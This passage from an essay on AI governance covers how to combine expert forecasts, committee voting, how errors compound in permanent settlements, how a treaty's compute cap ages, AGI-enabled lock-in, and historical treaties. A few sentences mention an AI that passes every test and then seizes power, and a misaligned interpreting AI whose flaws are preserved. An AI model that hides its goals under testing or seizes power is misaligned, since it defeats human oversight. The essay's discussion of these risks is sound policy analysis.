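If no single person has a good enough record, the obvious remedy is to ask several. There is an exact result about how much this helps, which Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 while studying groups of neural networks:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the predictions

The variance is the average squared distance between each prediction and the group's average. Suppose three advisers estimate that a rival would need 10, 20 and 60 months to copy a company's AI, and the true answer is 25. Their errors are 15, 5 and 35 months, so the average squared error is (225 + 25 + 1,225) / 3, or 491.7. The average prediction is 30, and the predictions lie 20, 10 and 30 months from it, so the variance is (400 + 100 + 900) / 3, or 466.7. The difference is 25, which is the squared error of the average prediction, since 30 is five months too high.

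*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof that starts by writing each adviser's error as the error of the group's average plus the adviser's distance from that average. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms disappear because the distances above and below the average cancel. This form of the result applies only to squared error, but it covers yes-or-no questions if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it that way and notes that researchers have found similar results for other ways of scoring.

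Variance can't be negative, so the average is never worse than its members are on average, though it can be worse than the best member. In the example, the adviser who said 20 was also off by five months, so if the company had known whom to trust, it would have gained nothing by asking the other two. It had no way to know that in advance, which is the practical argument for averaging.

The gain shrinks when people make the same mistake. If the three advisers had all trained with the same teacher and said 10, 12 and 14, the average squared error would be 171.7 but the variance only 2.7. The average of 12 months would be off by 13, almost as bad as the typical adviser. Asking more people like them would not help. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) describes an extension that splits a group's expected error into bias, variance and covariance, the last of which measures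 how far the members' errors move together. For n forecasters with no overall bias, equally large errors and the same correlation r between every pair, it reduces to this:

expected squared error of the group = expected squared error of one member × (r + (1 − r) / n)

If each member's expected squared error is 100 and the errors are independent, averaging ten members' estimates reduces it to 10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces it only to 55, and adding more members cannot bring it below 50. Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median forecast raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over all the questions. But the superforecasters put the chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3% and the experts put it at 8.6%, so no average of the two could have exceeded 8.6%.

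Adding weak members can also make a team less accurate. Wilson reports that while the ten best AI systems almost tied with the professionals, a team of all 274 scored −12.08. According to the review by technicalities and Yagudin, the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts outperformed American intelligence analysts, but a plain average of its human forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. The better method gave more weight to people who had been accurate before. A group designing a settlement could weight its members this way for questions about AI tests, where records exist, but hardly at all for questions about how a world council would behave.

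For an AI settlement, a useful wider group would contain people likely to make different mistakes. A MIRI researcher, a chip engineer, an arms inspector, a diplomat from a small country and a sceptic who thinks AGI is decades away would together add more than five MIRI researchers, provided each of them knew something about the question.

### Averages of estimates and conflicts of value

The identity applies only when there is a true answer to measure errors from. How long a rival would take to copy an AI has a true answer, even if nobody knows it yet. But suppose half the drafters want AI systems to have full voting rights and the other half want them to have none. Giving each system half a vote would be a compromise, and perhaps a good one, but we couldn't call it more accurate than what either side wanted. If a majority wants to keep a minority in slavery, averaging the two groups' wishes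 still gives a milder form of slavery.

In the discussion beneath *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, a commenter argued that there is no neutral way to combine people's values, because whoever picks the method has to use values to pick it. The commenter thought this was no great problem as long as people admit it. Another commenter replied that people who reflect will probably agree about slavery, and that where they only have different tastes, as with ice cream, a settlement can let them live differently. That removes many conflicts but not the one about voting rights, because a single electorate has to either include the AI systems or exclude them.

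Drafters can at least separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about priorities. If two governments want different limits on computing power because they disagree about how dangerous a training run of a given size is, combining their estimates should help. If they agree about the danger but one cares more about economic growth, they have to bargain.

### Soares's doubt about committees

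Soares thinks design by committee would not go well, judging by how committee-run institutions work today. He gives no examples, but simple arithmetic offers some support for his view. Suppose each of the council's fifteen members independently has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a training run is dangerous, and votes accordingly. A simple majority would be right about 79% of the time. But the charter requires ten votes to halt a run, so the council would halt only 40% of the dangerous runs, while a single member with sole power would halt 60%.

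The two-thirds rule does have a benefit, since the council would halt only about 3% of harmless runs, whereas the single member would halt 40%. Governments might never join a council that halted 40% of harmless runs. If the members share a mistake that leaves each with only a 40% chance of being right, a simple majority would be right just 21% of the time, so voting would be less accurate than relying on one member.

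Committees can also contradict themselves. Suppose three drafters will each support a halt only if a run is dangerous and a halt would work. One believes both. Another thinks the run is dangerous but a halt would fail, and the third thinks a halt would work but the run is safe. Two of the three then believe the run is dangerous and two believe a halt would work, but two vote against a halt. A charter that drafters write clause by clause could have the same fault, whereas a careful author working alone would probably notice it.

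Soares is right that a committee can write a worse text than one good author. But a small group with a powerful AI is likely to consist of colleagues who have read the same essays and joined because they already agreed, so their errors will be strongly correlated. Their draft might be more coherent than a committee's and still rest on a false belief they all share.

Outsiders can correct a small group's estimates without writing the text themselves. The American constitution of 1787 had many contributors, but one delegate, Gouverneur Morris, wrote most of the final wording, and the document had no force until the states ratified it. A small group could likewise ask thirty people from different fields for estimates, before any of them had heard the others' answers, and then write the text itself. That might take a few days, so there would often be time for it even in a serious emergency. Secrecy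 is the harder obstacle, because a company that plans to disable its rivals' computers can't ask thirty outsiders whether it has judged the danger correctly without risking that one of them will warn the rivals.

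## Can a few wrong details ruin a permanent settlement?

However carefully a group chooses its members, its draft will contain some errors, and a permanent settlement would keep them. Someone can therefore think the designers are as good as anybody else and still object to permanence, because a small chance of error in each of many details makes it likely that at least one is wrong.

Suppose a settlement works only if its designers get all ten of its independent details right. If they are 95% sure of each and their confidence is justified, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are overconfident and get only 75% of such details right, the chance is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

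If people repair nine in ten errors before they do lasting harm, the chance that a given detail is wrong and not repaired in time is 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5%. The chance that none of the ten details ruins the settlement is then 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. Overconfident designers who can repair their work therefore do better than well-calibrated designers who can't. If these numbers are anywhere near realistic, how a settlement can change matters more than who wrote it.

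### Linked errors and harmless ones

The ten details would probably not be independent, because several may depend on one belief about AI. Suppose the designers have a 70% chance of being right about AI in general. If they are right, they get 95% of the details right, and if they are wrong, they get 28% right. Their overall accuracy is still about 75%, but the chance that all ten details are right is now 42%, instead of the 6% it would be if the details were independent. The chance is higher because most of the errors occur when the designers are wrong about AI in general.

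But a shared false belief can also stop people from fixing errors. If people fix nine errors in ten whether or not the designers' picture is right, the chance of success is 81%. If the people in charge of repairs share that picture, and fix nothing when it is wrong, the chance drops to 67%. A review board made up of the designers' old colleagues might fail in this way.

Many errors do little harm. The American constitution survived even though its original method of choosing presidents broke down within ten years. If a settlement can survive any two wrong details out of ten, designers with a 75% chance of getting each detail right have a 53% chance of success, even if the errors are independent and none are repaired. Critics who rely on the 6% figure have to show that every detail is crucial, which is true of few institutions.

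Small errors about values may do more damage. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that an AI which understood everything people care about except their dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repeats of one excellent experience. That is plausible for an AI that pursues a fixed goal as hard as it can, but much less so for a charter that mostly leaves people free to choose, since bored people would do something else.

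### How a cap on computing power would age

A settlement can depend heavily on one technical premise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who all work at MIRI, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until people know how to do it safely, which they think might take decades. Their draft assumes that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power. Yudkowsky believed the opposite when he helped to found MIRI.

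The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models used in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Members must keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues say their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". This caution is a good sign, because critics accuse their organisation of overconfidence.

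The cap protects people only while a dangerous system needs more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. To measure this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the first model to reach a given capability level, finds later ones that matched it with less computing power, and fits a line through them if there are at least three. Estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

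The table applies these rates to the draft. The middle column gives the cap that would be as strict in three years as 10²⁴ is at the start.

| How fast the requirement falls | Equally strict cap after three years | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14.3 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 7.9 years |
| Halves every 8.4 months | 5.1 × 10²² | 4.7 years |
| Halves every 4.5 months | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2.5 years |
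| Falls to one-sixtieth every year | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because the draft treaty lets anyone train with up to 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do this in roughly a week. On the central estimate, within five years a small company could legally use unmonitored chips to train, in a week, a model that the treaty was originally meant to forbid.

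Judging by existing models, this could happen fairly soon. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023, and that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter as much computing power, but it scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a model as good as Kimi K2.5 will fit under the cap by about September 2027. Such comparisons can exaggerate the gain, because developers sometimes train a model on the output of a larger one and don't count the larger model's computing power. Under the treaty, nobody could train new large models to supply that output.

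Progress may also come in jumps, so a cap might stay adequate for years and then become far too high within months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the move from an older design to the transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computing power. The gains also depend on the size of the training run, and could be as small as a factor of 20 over ten years for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with a well-known estimate of 22,000 for large ones.

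The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on better algorithms. If the restrictions worked perfectly, the cap would not become outdated. But they depend on the political prediction that governments can stop thousands of researchers from working on a valuable problem and convince rival governments that they have done so. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Once a method is published, governments can't make everyone forget it, whereas they can raise a cap that proves too low.

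### Who would lower the cap?

Scher and colleagues expected the cap to need changes and included a procedure for changing it. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately lower it for thirty days. Keeping it lower after that requires the approval of an executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either country can veto the change.

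That prevents an overzealous official from shutting down an industry, but it makes the higher cap the default. If an American company is about to start a training run that the lower cap would forbid, Washington can save the run by withholding its approval. The drafters could reverse the default by having the cap fall by two-thirds each year unless both governments agreed to stop the reduction. The company would then need China's consent as well.

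An automatic schedule would contain a forecast too. If the requirement fell to one-sixtieth each year, the schedule would be far too slow, and if the research restrictions worked, it would soon outlaw harmless projects. The two governments could easily correct the second mistake, but the first might let someone build a system that nobody could stop. Designers who can't avoid errors can therefore choose rules that are more likely to be too strict than too loose. Scher and colleagues set their cap low partly for this reason, although too low a cap might deter governments from signing.

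A new cap also does nothing about models that already exist. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and modify, are even harder to withdraw. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models in general capability, though its earlier estimate was three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

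The draft gives members 120 days just to move their chips into monitored facilities. If governments began negotiating only after a closed model had shown a frightening ability, and took even a year, an open model with much the same ability would probably be available before they finished. Epoch measured the lags between closed and open models while developers were free to train whatever they liked, so a treaty already in force would lengthen them.

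The treaty has no expiry date, but its members hold a review conference every three years. All members may attend and recommend amendments, though only the council can adopt them. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The remaining members may still attack its AI facilities if it tries to build superintelligence. So the two strongest governments could revise the treaty whenever they agreed, but the others could not, and they could not easily leave.

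### How AI could make a settlement permanent

No government could make this treaty permanent today, because officials die, their successors want different things, and eventually a rival grows strong enough to ignore the rules. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how AGI could remove each of these obstacles.

Computers can store information for a very long time by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the rest. An institution could preserve its founders' aims this way, along with the AI systems that understood them. AI officials would not age, and each new one could be an exact copy of an original that the founders had tested. When an unexpected case arose, the institution could ask an unaltered copy of its first AI what the founders had meant. It would also need enough force to defeat rebels and rivals, which it might have if most of the world's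 economic and military powers had agreed to provide it.

All this assumes that people have learned to make AI systems pursue the aims they are given. Even then, lock-in would only be possible, and the founders might not want it. But if the assumptions hold, the usual argument that nothing lasts forever becomes a much weaker reason not to worry about permanent institutions.

Such an institution would not have to enforce the founders' text word for word. An AI that understood the purpose of the 10²⁴ cap could work out a better number every week. Under lock-in, a wrong technical detail might therefore do less harm than a wrong purpose. For example, the founders might define "dangerous" AI as AI that might kill people and overlook AI that makes a government impossible to remove. Their officials could then set caps that fit this definition well for a thousand years while a dictatorship used permitted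 systems to watch everyone.

This weakens the critics' argument that permanence makes every small technical error ruinous. However, the designers would have to know that the interpreting AI was aligned before they gave it power. If the AI was misaligned, the copies and backups would preserve that flaw too.

### Agreements about an unfamiliar world

People who sign an agreement before AGI arrives may know the possible outcomes without knowing which will happen. For instance, either the United States or China might end up ahead in AI, and a treaty can contain a clause for each case. It is harder to provide for an outcome nobody has thought of. The words of an agreement may also lose their meaning. A promise to protect "employees" would protect few people if AI systems did nearly all the work.

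Courts have sometimes excused people from contracts when later events defeated the contract's purpose. In 1902 a Londoner hired rooms to watch Edward VII's coronation procession, which was then postponed because the king fell ill. The contract didn't mention the coronation, but the court excused him from paying the balance because both sides had known what the rooms were for. Treaty law has a similar but very narrow exception for fundamental changes that the parties did not foresee. Drafters can also leave a decision to a later body and limit what it may decide. For example, a treaty could let a panel of engineers set the cap each year, but never above 10²⁴.

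These methods work less well if AI has made one side much stronger. A state that promised to share its power, and then gained an overwhelming lead, could claim that circumstances had changed fundamentally and that the promise was void. The claim would have some merit, but the promise was meant for exactly that situation. Agreements therefore need to be flexible about how members carry out a promise and much stricter about who can escape it.

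The Treaty of Tordesillas was an agreement about a world its makers barely knew. In 1494, about fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Spain could claim new lands west of the line, and Portugal could claim those to the east. The treaty didn't specify which of the islands to measure from or how long a league was, and nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea. It also didn't settle where the two zones met on the far side of the globe. Both countries later claimed the spice-growing Moluccas, and in 1529 Spain gave up its claim in return for money.

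Spain and Portugal negotiated over the gaps in the Treaty of Tordesillas and mostly avoided fighting each other over colonies, although the arithmetic of ten crucial details implies that the treaty should have been a disaster for them. They succeeded partly because neither could dominate the other and both could sign a new treaty. But France, England and the Netherlands never accepted the line, and nobody asked the people who lived in the lands it divided. Spain and Portugal annulled the treaty in 1750, but more than 200 million Brazilians still speak Portuguese, partly because the line left the eastern part of South America to Portugal.

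The treaty is some evidence that signatories can tolerate bad technical details if they can correct them. It also suggests that such corrections serve those who take part in the talks. An AI settlement between two powers could be very good at fixing their problems while leaving everyone else's to get worse.

### Temporary institutions

Making an institution temporary is one way to keep correction possible. Governments did this in 1964 when they set up Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites. Nobody had yet run a global satellite system, and engineers had not settled which kind of orbit to use. The members therefore signed interim agreements and promised to negotiate permanent ones after they had some experience. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, began with about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements of 1971 limited any member to 40% and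 gradually moved management to an international staff.

This case is encouraging because the United States, the strongest member, gave up its majority without a war or a crisis. But a satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so the Americans could not have run a useful global system without partners. A state whose AI could supply its goods, weapons and scientific research might not need anyone, and would then have little reason to offer better terms when the interim period ended.

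The talks also took longer than planned. The interim agreements set a target of 1970 for permanent ones, but these did not take effect until 1973. A cap on computing power could become far too high during a delay that long.

Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until the new ones replaced them. A stricter version would make an institution lapse unless its members voted to renew it. That rule works well for emergency powers, because the people who hold them have to ask for them again. It is much riskier for a cap that prevents a catastrophe, because one stubborn government could end the protection by refusing to vote. The better default depends on whether the institution or its absence is more dangerous, and the designers of an AI settlement disagree about that.

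Expiry dates can also fail to limit power. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. That may have been justified, but the officials who used the powers knew the most about them and had an incentive to say they worked. An AI agency would have the same advantage, and might also have AI systems to help it argue for renewal.

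Designers can also get revision clauses wrong. They may set too long a review period or give the veto to the wrong country. That people will repair nine errors in ten is therefore another forecast, and overconfident designers will probably overestimate the repair rate too. If people repair only half the errors, the figure of 78% falls to 26%. That is still far better than 6%, so even a mediocre revision clause is worth having.

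### Resilience instead of forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policy to rely less on forecasts. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. But they recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the main assumptions behind those policies prove wrong.

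They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to support a cost-benefit calculation. They argue that we can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of earlier ones, but that we have no useful reference class or precise model for AI. They prefer resilience, which means acting beforehand to limit the harm from unpredictable shocks. Their examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, reports of AI accidents, and more technical experts in government.

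Narayanan and Kapoor reject treaties like MIRI's. They say that as training becomes cheaper, monitoring data centres becomes less practical, and restrictions have to become more draconian to keep working. They add that a world that relied on such restrictions would be badly prepared if someone leaked a powerful model. Barnett agrees that better algorithms make a cap less effective over time, but he concludes that governments should act soon, while the chips are still concentrated in a few large data centres.

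This is a strong argument against relying on a cap alone. A country that had also improved its cyber security and its ability to contain epidemics would suffer less if the cap failed. Most of these measures would help whether AGI came in 2028 or 2060, so a designer with a terrible record of predicting dates could safely recommend them. The two camps also share some policies. MIRI's draft, too, protects whistleblowers, because governments would need them to discover secret training runs.

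But resilience also depends on forecasts. It works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control, because they expect unreliable systems to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts them with important ones. If a system could behave well in every test and then seize power, society would have no chance to recover and improve its defences.

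They accept that some of their policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. One is encouraging open models, which they cautiously recommend while governments prepare to change course if necessary. This is the weakest part of their plan, because governments can't recall a model that millions of people have downloaded. Barnett lists releasing a catastrophically dangerous model among the things that are almost impossible to reverse. Someone who opposes permanent settlements because they can't be repaired has the same reason to be careful with open models.

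### Bargains that cannot wait

Delaying a settlement can be dangerous too. Suppose another year of study would raise the chance of getting a permanent settlement right from 60% to 80%, but carry a 5% risk of catastrophe in the meantime. Waiting gives a 76% chance of success (0.95 × 0.8), so it is better than signing now. If the risk is 30%, waiting gives only a 56% chance, so signing now is better. The designers therefore need to forecast the danger to decide whether they have time to improve their forecasts. A revisable settlement partly avoids this problem, because people can sign it and keep studying.

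Fin Moorhouse identifies another drawback in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Some good bargains are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, you can't insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

His main example is a race between the United States and China. Each country has an even chance of winning 10,000 units of future resources, and the loser gets 1. Each values equal proportional gains equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth the same to each as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1), or 100 units. An agreement to split the resources equally would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times that amount. But once one side is more than about 92% likely to win, it prefers the gamble to an equal split, and after it has won,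 it has no reason to bargain.

If the powers don't agree to share before one of them wins, the winner may control any later process for making lasting decisions. This is a good objection to anyone who wants to leave all such decisions to a later process, as Soares does. Moorhouse adds that a divided future would leave room for different values and for trade between them.

But overconfidence could prevent the bargain. If each government is 95% sure it will win, each values the gamble at 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300 units. Together they would want about 12,600 of the 10,000 units available, so no division could satisfy both. The designers' forecasts about AI matter directly, because a government that listened to overconfident advisers would reject an excellent deal.

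Moorhouse admits that people might also make foolish deals before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs quickly for very little, and a small number of insiders became enormously rich. He suggests several guardrails:

- Only people who pass a demanding test of understanding may make such deals.
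- An impartial judge, perhaps a future AI model that both sides choose in advance, can void a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it.
- Nobody may stake more than a fixed share of their future resources, such as 10%.

The test might protect ordinary citizens, but two presidents seem unlikely to take it. A more serious weakness of voiding deals between great powers is that the winner would always have a motive to call the deal unwise. If the winner also controlled the computers that ran the judge, the loser could hardly rely on the verdict. Moorhouse also considers deals that the parties renegotiate after perhaps twenty years. He points out that a side that had become stronger would then demand better terms, and that both sides might race for an advantage as the date approached.

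The limit on stakes is much more promising. Moorhouse proposes it for individuals, but we can apply it to his two powers. If they agree to share only 10% of future resources equally, the winner ends up with 9,500 units and the loser with about 500. At even odds, this is worth about 2,200 guaranteed units to each of them, compared with 100 if they have no deal and 5,000 if they share everything. Even if both were so overconfident that each was 95% sure of winning, they would still prefer this deal to none, because the winner would give up so little to insure against losing nearly everything.

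Moorhouse's general case for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to benefit and nobody else is hurt. It is doubtful that nobody else would be hurt by a deal like this one, because two governments would be dividing resources that the rest of the world might also claim. Other countries might do no worse than if a single power took everything, but they would do better if the deal set aside a share for them. The winner might also refuse to hand over what it had promised, since no court could force it to. It would at least be less tempted to break a promise that meant giving up 500 units than one that meant giving up 5,000.
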